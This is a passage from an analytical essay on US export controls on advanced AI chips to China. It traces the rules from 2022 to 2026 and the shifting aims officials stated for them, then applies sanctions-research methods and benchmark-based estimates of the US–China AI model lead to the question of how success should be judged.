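# How the aims of US chip export controls decide what counts as success

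## The controls and the aims officials have stated for them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government license before they sell advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, or the machines that make them, to buyers in China. These restrictions are export controls, the laws by which a government decides which goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions.

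Two administrations have revised the chip controls several times, usually to tighten them and sometimes to loosen them. Officials have given several reasons for the controls: Chinese weapons programs, surveillance, the American lead in technology, China's ability to train the strongest AI models, and more recently the spread of American technology around the world. Someone worried about Chinese missiles and someone worried about American chip sales abroad may look for different things in the same trade figures.

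### What the controls cover

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations in parallel. Developers buy these chips for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In training, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its internal values to improve its output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes thousands of advanced chips working together. The finished model also needs compute for every answer it gives, so a country short of chips can serve fewer users and run fewer experiments even when its models are good.

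The first rule was based on the idea that AI performance depends on the quality of each chip multiplied by the number of chips a developer can link together, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. BIS therefore limited both a chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, easily got around the second limit by designing two versions of its best products for China, the A800 and H800, with links that ran at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. Chinese developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though less efficiently.

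The US later added memory to the controls because a fast processor sits idle when data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory, which very few companies can make, stacks memory chips in layers close to the processor. It delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second, compared with about 25 gigabytes per second for conventional memory.

The controls on chipmaking exist because China could otherwise make the chips it can no longer buy. They cover the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, and the parts that Chinese firms might use to build that equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release from the day of the first rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the thresholds. For logic chips, which perform calculations, the threshold is 16 or 14 nanometers, a label for a generation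 of manufacturing in which smaller numbers mean newer processes. Two kinds of memory chips have separate thresholds. The controls do not cover older types of chips, such as those used in washing machines and car airbags.

Two further provisions extend the rule beyond exports from the United States. American citizens and residents need a license to help an advanced Chinese chip factory. BIS also claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips from other firms' designs, therefore cannot make a restricted chip for a Chinese designer and ship it to China.

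For four years the controls applied to the movement of chips but not to remote access, so a Chinese company could rent chips in a data center in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

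### Who decides

Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips* explains that a license requirement gives the government a veto over a sale but does not ban it outright. BIS receives the application and reviews it with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The applicant should expect a refusal if they apply a "presumption of denial," but the outcome is open under "case-by-case" review. The October 2022 rule put most applications under a presumption of denial and reserved case-by-case review for chip factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

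Approval rates are a poor measure of how strict this system is. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, discussed them at a public event on October 27, 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published the transcript as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Critics had told Estevez that BIS approved 95% of licenses for China. He put the figure closer to 67%, and added that companies don't apply when they know they will be refused, and that many applications BIS sends back with questions are never resubmitted.

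BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive specified American goods. A committee from the same four departments approves every addition and removal. Estevez disliked hearing the list called a blacklist, because BIS can still approve an older machine for a listed company while refusing it a newer one.

The formal arrangement does not always show who made a decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip five weeks after President Trump announced the change, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS said when it released the rule. That month the Associated Press reported a quarrel between Treasury and Commerce,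 in a story ABC News carried as *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce acted late against a company suspected of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer who may not legally receive them. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to protect relations with China. Maintaining good relations with China is not a stated purpose of the controls, but it evidently affects their timing.

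### The main rules, 2022 to 2026

The CSIS guide covers the first three steps below in detail. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the later history of the AI Diffusion Rule and the remote-access rule.

- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. It tightens existing restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations.
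- October 2023: BIS drops the limit on link speed, adds a test of how much processing power a chip packs into its area, and brings the A800 and H800 under control. It extends the restrictions to 43 more countries to prevent resale. From November 2023 exporters also need a license to sell to Chinese-headquartered firms located outside China, a requirement that BIS restated in guidance in May 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reported.
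- December 2, 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, and puts 140 companies on the Entity List. Some of them have ties to Huawei, the Chinese technology company whose AI chips compete with Nvidia's. The House China Select Committee (2024) welcomed both the memory controls and the Huawei listings.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
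- March 2025: The Trump administration blacklists dozens more Chinese organizations, as noted in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.
- January 15, 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 19, 2026: A new rule requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

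### The aims of autumn 2022

The best-known statement of the controls' purpose came from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, in a speech on technology strategy on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first rule. The text published by the White House has a few sentences on export controls, among passages on research funding, skilled immigration and alliances. Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" approach, in which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and that this was no longer enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

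Sullivan's examples in that sentence are chips. He mentions AI elsewhere in the speech, in a list of computing-related technologies he thought especially important. Later accounts tend to combine the two. The CSIS guide, for example, presents his phrase as an aim for technologies "like AI". That is a fair reading of the speech as a whole, but a lead in chips can grow while a lead in AI models shrinks, or the reverse. Sullivan did not specify a size for either lead. He also described another use for export controls, arguing that the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that controls can impose costs on an adversary and wear down its forces over time.

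In its October 7 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming. BIS said China was also using supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI to monitor and track its own citizens. The agency stated that it sought to protect American security and foreign policy interests by restricting China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, intelligence collection and analysis, and surveillance.

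The rule is broader than these purposes, since it restricts sales to commercial buyers as well as to the army. BIS justified the breadth by pointing to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the armed forces, which makes it hard to tell where a given item will end up. The wording of the central sentence is also open to interpretation. BIS meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips "or further develop AI", for uses contrary to American interests. Someone who stresses the first half of that sentence will read it as a policy against Chinese AI in general, but the qualification at the end points back to military, intelligence and police uses.

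Estevez defended this combination at the CNAS event after an analyst from the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the rule might damage China's economy more than its military, and asked whether BIS weighed that. Estevez replied that it could be a consideration, but that national security would override it. He said the controls were not about the "economic destruction of China" and left most of the Chinese chip industry alone.

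Estevez was less precise about the lead the United States wanted. He took up Sullivan's point and said that the country was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead: "We're now just trying to keep ahead." Taken literally, this is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's, since any lead would satisfy it. He probably didn't mean it literally, because another of his answers fits the larger aim. Asked whether the limits on chips would rise as technology advanced, he said he expected them to stay where they were. With a fixed limit, the chips that China may buy fall further behind the best American ones every year.

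A rule has legal force, and the purposes BIS writes into it are tied to the standard for licenses. BIS presumes it will deny a license because of the risk that buyers will use the goods against American security or foreign policy interests, including human rights. Officials shape their speeches for an audience, and the speeches are not binding, but they can still be the better guide to what a government wants. The law firm Covington (2022) told clients that the October rules reflected a "new approach to technology containment" that Sullivan's speech had previewed, although the purposes BIS set out in the rule do not include keeping a lead.

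Outside analysts have inferred further aims. The second CSIS paper lists the stated purpose, which concerns uses contrary to American interests, alongside three strategic goals identified by the CSIS analyst Greg Allen: to impair Chinese AI by cutting off high-end chips, to stop China from making such chips itself, and to stop it from making the machines needed to produce them. These goals describe well what the rule does, but they are Allen's inference, so anyone who judges the controls by them is using his account of the aims rather than the officials' own.

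### Frontier models and the remarks about holding China back

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, spoke about the controls more often than anyone else in the cabinet, and her emphasis varied. On December 2, 2023, she told a defense forum in California that China could not have the most advanced chips. She also warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get under a limit and the chip still enabled AI work, she would control it "the very next day". She knew that chip executives in the audience were unhappy about lost revenue. According to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*, she told them "Such is life" and said that national security mattered more than short-term revenue.

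Later that month, in an interview reported in Reuters' *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China*, she said Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China because most of them would go to commercial uses. She made an exception for the most powerful chips, "which would enable China to train their frontier models". In the October 2022 rule, the danger was what the Chinese state does with computing, but in this interview she treated a Chinese frontier model as itself the thing to prevent, whoever trains it and for whatever purpose.

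She still stated the military aim in March 2024, when she spoke on a visit to the Philippines of denying China the most sophisticated American chips for "their military advancement" (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024). A month later, when a television interviewer asked her about a Huawei phone with a surprisingly advanced Chinese-made chip, she judged the administration's policy by the quality of Chinese chips. She said the chip was years behind American technology and that the gap was a sign the policy had succeeded (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024).

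Her last major interview in office, with the Wall Street Journal in December 2024, drew the most attention. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand", she said. Asia Times quotes the rest of her argument, that the only way to beat China is to stay ahead of it by running faster and innovating more. She thought federal money for American chip factories and research mattered more for this than export controls, which she called "speed bumps". Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’*, also report her view that keeping sensitive technology from Beijing remained important, though many readers took her remarks as an admission of failure. If the controls are speed bumps, their success depends on how long they delay China and how the United States uses that time.

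### The Trump administration's wording

By January 2026, the lead that Sullivan had called for in a speech had become a stated aim in a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales, begins from "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and refers to the security benefits of American leadership in AI. It also comes closer to setting a measurable limit than any of the earlier statements. Its conditions are meant to ensure, among other things, that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed US capabilities or supply capacity in a way that would harm American security. One condition caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number that the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

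That aim is about relative quantities, so China may have more American compute than before as long as it does not have too much by comparison. The aim can be met even if Chinese laboratories are able to train a frontier model, which was Raimondo's concern in 2023.

The administration has added a commercial aim. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes, while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten US security. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) In speeches and interviews, officials have talked more bluntly about market share, with 80% of the world market as one definition of winning, and about keeping Chinese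 developers dependent on American chips so that they do not turn to Huawei's.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had already presented the AI Diffusion Rule partly as a way to make exports easier to destinations that raised no security concerns. Under Trump, officials began to count sales, including some sales to China, as an achievement of the policy, whereas Raimondo had considered the controls worth the lost sales.

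### The complaint about moving goalposts

Chip companies noticed the variety of aims early on. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* describes confusion that peaked after Raimondo's December 2023 interview, and five years of uncertainty for companies under the first Trump administration and Biden. Its version of her words, that the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models", is stronger than the Reuters text, in which she says only which chips Nvidia may not ship and why.

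The purpose of the controls mattered to the companies in practice. A sale to an online retailer with good safeguards should be acceptable if the purpose is to keep chips from the Chinese military, but the retailer may be exactly the wrong customer if the purpose is to keep China from developing frontier models, because some of the country's strongest AI laboratories belong to commercial internet companies. And once Raimondo had promised to restrict any redesigned chip that still served AI, chip designers could no longer rely on the published limits alone and had to guess at the intention behind them.

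Officials could reply that one policy can serve several goals, and much in the record supports this. The October 2022 rule listed military, intelligence and surveillance purposes together and mentioned the development of AI. The same cluster of chips can train a chatbot or simulate a warhead. The dates also do not show one aim replacing another, because Raimondo returned to the military argument three months after talking about frontier models.

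This answers the charge of inconsistency better than it solves the companies' practical problem. Goals that support the same decision on whether to restrict a chip can still require different limits, and the limits are what matter to a company. The conflict is clearest over sales to China. An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center is a loss if the aim is to limit Chinese compute, but a gain if the aim is to keep Chinese developers on American technology.

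The table lists each stated aim with the measurement needed to check it. It uses three terms for these measurements. The frontier lead is how far ahead in time the best American models are of the best Chinese ones. A country's compute stock is the total processing power of the AI chips its firms can use at a given date. The technology stack is the set of layers in an AI system: chips, cloud services, models and applications.

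| Aim | Where officials stated it | Measure it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict computing for Chinese military modernization, including nuclear weapons and missiles | Rule, October 2022 | What Chinese forces and weapons laboratories can do with AI and supercomputers, and on which chips |
| Restrict computing for intelligence work and surveillance | Rule, October 2022 | The reach and quality of Chinese surveillance and intelligence systems |
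| Keep as large a lead as possible, or "technological superiority" | Sullivan's speech, September 2022; rule, January 2026 | The gap between American and Chinese chips; the frontier lead |
| Keep China from making advanced chips | Rule, October 2022; Raimondo interview, April 2024 | The generation and number of chips that Chinese factories produce; Huawei's output |
| Prevent China from training frontier models | Raimondo interview, December 2023 | Whether Chinese developers have frontier models, and how much compute they can put into training one |
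| Slow China down while the United States runs faster | Estevez, October 2022; Raimondo interview, December 2024 | The length of the delay, compared with where China would have been without the controls |
| Keep China's computing capability from exceeding American capability or supply | Rule, January 2026 | The compute stock of each country |
| Spread American technology and keep foreign developers dependent on it | BIS press release, November 2026; speeches and interviews | The world market share of the American technology stack; Huawei's share in China and abroad |

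## What has to be settled before a control can be called a success

To judge whether a policy has worked, we need to know its goal and whether it contributed to the result, as well as the result itself. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House committee on China that the best Chinese AI models trail the American frontier "by several months or more". Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead at all can call that gap a success, while someone who wants a two-year lead has to call it a failure. Both would still need to show that the export controls contributed to the gap.

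Before an aim can serve as a test of success, someone has to decide which outcome to measure, what threshold it must reach, what baseline to compare it with, when to judge it, and what losses are acceptable. Officials have usually named an outcome and left most of the rest unspecified. In the law journal article *Chips, China and Choke Points* (2025), Steinfeld doubts that the government has a long-term strategy for the controls and says that if it does, officials have not articulated it.

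### The five parts of a test

Whether a control counts as a success can depend on which outcome is measured. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Raimondo told a Senate committee that this was "incredibly disturbing". According to Steinfeld, other officials replied that the chip did not perform well enough for the market Huawei wanted to reach, and that SMIC could not make enough of them for that market. Raimondo's alarm makes sense if the outcome is the most advanced chip a Chinese factory can produce, but the phone is much less worrying if the outcome is the number of good chips China can produce.

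A threshold sets how much of the outcome is enough. It can be a range or a series of grades, since few policies succeed or fail completely, but some possible results must fall short of it. In *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts* (2000), the political scientist Bruce Jentleson wanted measures that register partial success, but he also warned against setting the bar so low that any achievement clears it. Estevez's "just trying to keep ahead" comes close to setting the bar that low, since even a one-week lead would clear it.

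The hardest thing to settle is the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the control. Suppose Chinese factories make 100,000 AI chips in the year before a control and 300,000 three years later. The tripling alone doesn't show that the control failed. If the factories would have made a million chips without it, the control cut their output by 70%. If they would have made only 200,000, because the control itself pushed Beijing into spending more on chip factories, it raised their output by half. Analysts can get the 300,000 from statistics, but they can only estimate what the factories would have made without the control.

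People often judge a policy against the situation before it because they can look that up. David Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999), argued that a government choosing whether to act should instead compare the results of acting with what would follow if it did nothing or did something else. It also has to define what doing nothing would mean. Some critics of the American grain embargo said that Washington should have done nothing about grain when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. But the United States had already agreed to sell the Soviets 25 million tons for the following year, so doing nothing would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record.

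It is also hard to establish what would have happened without the October 2022 rule. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and SMIC since 2020, so China's access to American technology would have been restricted anyway. Beijing would also still have supported its chip industry. In 2020, 22,000 Chinese firms registered as chip companies to qualify for subsidies, including some from businesses such as seafood and online gambling. Steinfeld thinks China was always going to invest in chips to some extent, but that American restrictions gave Chinese firms that preferred foreign suppliers a reason to buy at home. Analysts who attribute all or none of China's later progress to the controls are using an extreme baseline.

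Weak enforcement also complicates the comparison. Jentleson warned of false negatives, in which a measure failed but could have worked if the government had carried it out better. If smugglers bring large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, that is evidence against the controls as BIS has enforced them, but weaker evidence of how the same rules would work with more inspectors.

The date on which a control is judged matters because its effects arrive at different speeds. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, published in February 2024, describes the Biden administration's policy as one for five years or longer. Some of the effects it lists came quickly. By February 2023, SMIC was warning that trouble getting equipment might delay mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters. Others take longer. Chinese chipmakers postponed part of the damage by stocking up on Dutch and Japanese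 machines before those countries' own restrictions took full effect. American firms that lose Chinese customers have less money for research, and CSIS expects this to weaken them over time, if at all. Judging a control early may therefore miss harm to both sides, and the right date depends on how long one thinks the contest will last.

Finally, a test of success needs a limit on cost. When Washington tightened its rules in April 2025, Nvidia expected a loss of $5.5 billion, a figure Steinfeld cites. Raimondo was willing to accept lost revenue, but neither she nor her successor has said how much would be too much. The costs can also undermine the aim. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that the Trump administration judges the AI race by market share while requiring Nvidia and other chipmakers to hand over a cut of their sales to China, money they could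 have used to build faster.

### A maximum and a target

Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible" specifies a kind of outcome but no threshold for success. If the American lead turns out to be six months, a supporter of the controls can say that this was the most anyone could have achieved, given smuggling and reluctant allies, while a critic can say that a better policy would have produced a year. Both views are consistent with a six-month lead, and they would be equally consistent with a lead of six weeks or six years. To show that the United States had missed Sullivan's aim, the critic would have to establish how large a lead had been possible, which is harder than measuring the actual lead.

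An official can still use the phrase to choose between two rules, by asking which would leave the larger lead. But it doesn't tell the official when to stop, because if no lead is ever large enough, there is always a reason to restrict one more product. Steinfeld contrasts Sullivan's aim with the aim of keeping a slight but continuous lead, and expects controls to grow broader over time.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, gave a much more testable answer in 2025. According to MeriTalk, he said that if American technology made up, say, 80% of global compute in five years' time, "that means that we won". That answer specifies an outcome, a threshold and a date. If the share in 2030 is 60%, the United States will have missed the target, even if people think a higher share was impossible. Sacks has similarly described losing as a world in which Chinese technology has 80%, so a wide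 range of results would be neither a win nor a loss.

Sacks's target is clear, but it lacks a baseline. Nvidia alone controlled about 85% of the world market for graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, according to Fortune (2026). A share of chip sales is not a share of the world's compute, but if the two are close, the United States was above the target well before the target date. Its share could then fall for years and still meet Sacks's definition of winning, so meeting the target would be weak evidence that the policy worked.

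Baldwin observed that a leader may state modest goals in public to claim victory later, and he thought scholars should judge a policy by its makers' real goals. That advice is sound but hard to follow for the chip controls, because officials have given many goals and an analyst has to decide which were real.

### How researchers have scored economic sanctions

Scholars of economic sanctions, which restrict trade or finance to put pressure on another country, have argued about the same problem since the 1980s. In 1985, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott began the best-known attempt to count how often sanctions work. The third edition of their study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, appeared in 2007.

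*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each case from 1 to 4 on two scales. The first rates the policy result, from failed (1) to successful (4), and the second rates the sanctions' contribution to it, from none or negative (1) to significant (4). A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both scales. Sanctions are therefore counted as a failure when a government got everything it wanted with only minor help from them (4 × 2 = 8), but as a success when it got part of what it wanted and they made a modest contribution (3 × 3 = 9). The 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 of them, about a third, as successes.

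Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined those 40 cases using a stricter standard. The target had to concede a significant part of the demands after the threat or use of sanctions, and there could be no more credible explanation for its change in behavior. Only 5 of the 40 met this standard, less than 5% of the original 115. The table shows how he classified the other 35 and which part of a test of success each group of disagreements mainly concerns.

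| Reclassified as | Cases | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by force, the threat of force or a foreign-backed coup | 18 | Baseline: what would have happened without sanctions |
| No meaningful concession by the target | 8 | Threshold: how much the target has to give up |
| Trade disputes and the like, not sanctions | 6 | Outcome: which kind of goal counts |
| Impossible to determine | 3 | Baseline: too little evidence about why the target gave way |
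| Success | 5 | None |

Rhodesia is an example from the largest group. Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions after 1965, and white minority rule ended in 1979, so sanctions were scored as partly responsible. Pape replied that they had little effect on the economy for ten years, and that the government sought terms only when guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. The Suez dispute of 1956 raises the question of how large a concession must be to count. Egypt refused international control of the canal and agreed only to let foreign ships use their own pilots under an Egyptian pilot's authority. Pape considered that too trivial to count as a concession.

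Elliott answered in 1998 that Pape had misread the study's purpose. She and her colleagues had asked whether and how sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape stood by his findings in the same exchange, which the journal summarizes with his *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Her answer is a fair defense of cases like Rhodesia, where sanctions and war put pressure on the same government and one can reasonably credit both. It does not defend cases like Greece in 1925. The League of Nations made Greece back down, but the League's council had rejected economic sanctions in favor of a show of naval force, so sanctions could not have contributed. Jentleson also found the evidence behind the original scores thin, selective and mostly from secondary sources.

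Sixteen years later, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014), Hufbauer, one of the study's authors, called his team's standards "tolerant" and wrote that success is in the eye of the beholder. By then the team counted about a third of 224 sanctions episodes as successes. He defended the low bar by arguing that total victory is rare in diplomacy and even in war.

Neither success rate transfers easily to the chip controls. The target of sanctions, in Pape's sense, can end them by doing what the other side demands, but the United States has not told China what it could do to get the chips back. The controls look more like what he called a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary specific goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military capabilities. He left such embargoes out of his study, so his 5 successes in 115 cases are not evidence that they fail. Hufbauer's team did include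 cases that aimed to weaken a country's military, and the figures in Hufbauer's essay give 10 successes in 32 such cases. But that group includes both world wars, and its cases were judged by the same tolerant standard as the rest.

The idea that a measure can succeed at one aim and fail at another does carry over to chip controls. Pape described the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War as both a success and a failure. It helped weaken the German military and so contributed to its defeat. It was also meant to cause enough hardship to turn the German public against the war, but it failed to do that, because the government gave up only when it saw that its military position was hopeless.

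### Costs and alternatives

Baldwin thought both sides of this debate had asked too narrow a question. A policymaker wants to know how effective sanctions will be, for which goals and against which targets, what they will cost, and how they compare with the other options. The two marks in the original score leave most of this out. Hufbauer and colleagues did rate the cost to the country imposing the sanctions, on a separate scale that ran from a net gain to a major loss. That rating did not affect the success score, so a policy could badly hurt the country that adopted it and still get the full 16 points.

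Baldwin proposed judging success by effectiveness, the cost to the user, the cost to the target, and how much each side has at stake. He had no formula for adding these up, since governments have no common unit like a company's profits. He also treated whether sanctions worked and whether a government should have used them as separate questions, because a policy that is unlikely to succeed can still be the right choice if every alternative is even less likely to succeed.

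A critic of the chip controls has to do more than list their failures. The critic also has to show that an alternative would have done better, such as selling China weaker chips or spending more on American research. Supporters have a similar burden. Under a rule that Baldwin borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon, anyone comparing a cheap policy that achieves little with an expensive one that achieves more should add to the cheap policy whatever the savings could buy. For the chip controls, the alternative of allowing a sale therefore includes the research that an American company could have paid for with the revenue. Jentleson accepted the need for such comparisons but cautioned that an option can look attractive beside the others and still have little chance of achieving its goal.

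The most disputed of Baldwin's dimensions is the cost to the target, which matters here because Sullivan had praised export controls for imposing costs on adversaries. Steinfeld concludes that the chip controls have achieved this goal, since Chinese chip companies have clearly suffered, but almost any restriction would hurt the companies it targets. Pape objected that if imposing sanctions counts as a success, failure becomes impossible and the claim can't be tested. Hufbauer also refused to count economic damage as success, since Western sanctions had hurt the Russian economy without getting Russia to leave Crimea.

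Baldwin defended the cost measure with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A man buys a bullet, and his enemy buys a bulletproof vest to protect himself. The man wasted his money if the vest was cheap, but made a good investment if it was expensive, even though he never hit anyone. A policy can fail this version of the test because it compares the costs on both sides. For chips, it compares what China spends on replacing American technology with what American firms lose in sales. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a vest only protects its owner. If China's spending leaves it with a competitive chip industry, the money was an investment as much as a cost.

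### One author, three verdicts

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025), the historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, applied three tests of whether the controls had achieved their goals and reached a different verdict on each. He found that China's chipmaking had slowed significantly, that the quality of Chinese AI models had hardly suffered, and that the controls had severely limited China's ability to supply AI infrastructure, meaning the chips and servers in data centers, to the rest of the world. These findings rest on what was known in mid-2025, and later sections update the evidence.

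Miller's approach has an advantage over a single score because critics who point to good Chinese models and supporters who point to Huawei's lack of chips can both be right. The controls are also at least two policies, one of which can work while the other disappoints, and Miller linked each to a different result. He traced the slowdown in chipmaking to restrictions on manufacturing equipment, which he saw as a large part of the reason Huawei had so little to sell abroad. In his view, the restrictions on chip sales had failed to hold back Chinese models.

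The three tests do not share a baseline, however. For chipmaking, Miller asked how much progress China would have made without controls, and argued that SMIC could have become second only to TSMC in advanced chips. For models, he mainly compared Chinese systems with American ones on standard benchmarks and found no significant gap. That comparison shows how close the two countries were, but not what the controls did, because without them Chinese developers might have been level with the Americans anyway, or ahead. Miller quotes the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that bans on advanced chips, not money, were his problem, which is at least a hint that the company would have done more with better access.

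Huawei's absence from foreign markets is easy to see. The only example Miller found of Huawei infrastructure abroad was an announced plan to install 3,000 of its chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. It is less certain that export controls caused this absence, because Miller also credited the quality of Nvidia's chips and its software, which would have helped Nvidia without any controls. Some of the absence would therefore probably remain under free trade in chips, but the essay does not estimate how much.

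Miller set no thresholds either. "Significantly" and "severely" are reasonable summaries of his evidence, but another analyst could accept the same facts and choose milder words. His conclusions also depend on which outcomes he chose to assess. He noted that a shortage of chips may have made it harder for Chinese companies to serve many users at once, and that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing a popular model in early 2025. If he had treated the number of users served as a separate test, he might have reached a fourth verdict, though he thought the evidence was unclear because many Chinese data centers seemed to be partly idle.

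Miller's most favorable result, a slowdown in Chinese chipmaking, depends partly on his starting date. He counted from 2018, when Washington began pressing the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and he believed SMIC would otherwise have received its first one in 2019. An assessment of the October 2022 rule alone has to exclude that earlier decision, and with it much of the slowdown he credited to the controls.

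## The lead of American over Chinese AI models, in months

Miller compared Chinese and American models by their benchmark scores and found no significant gap. People debating export controls usually express the American frontier lead in time instead, such as two months, eight months or a year. Analysts can't observe this lead directly, so they estimate it from test scores, and the result depends heavily on the choices they make. For one Chinese model released in July 2026, one analyst's estimates ranged from six weeks to eleven months.

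### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or faulty programs to repair, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. One benchmark can't track progress for long, because strong models eventually solve nearly all of it. So analysts combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so an examiner can compare students who sat different exams, as long as the exams overlap.

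The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, uses the simplest version. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and 400 extra points of capability multiply its odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, a score of 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times higher. If the DeepSeek model has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

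The research group Epoch AI maintains a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also estimates how sharply the scores on each benchmark rise with capability, as explained by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

To turn scores into time, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better. The gap is the time between the two days. When the American frontier moves faster, the same difference in scores equals fewer months, so a Chinese model that stays the same number of points behind will seem to catch up. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, and a point equals about 26 days. Before then,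 it rose by only 6 points a year, and a point equaled two months.

Nearly all published figures for the lead are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. A forward-looking figure estimates how long China will need to reach today's American level. The two are equal if both countries advance at the same steady pace, but otherwise they can differ widely. A government that wants to know how long a new capability will remain exclusively American needs the forward-looking figure, which requires a forecast.

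### The estimates by Epoch and CAISI

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap was measured in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other, which tends to shorten the gap.

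The table extends the record with the scores Epoch AI had published as of September 1, 2026. It uses the same calculation, without the one-point allowance, for five days on which a Chinese developer set a new high score for China.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Leading American model that day | Difference in ECI points | Backward-looking gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | o1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
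| July 25, 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | o3-pro | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| January 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7.6 | 5.0 |
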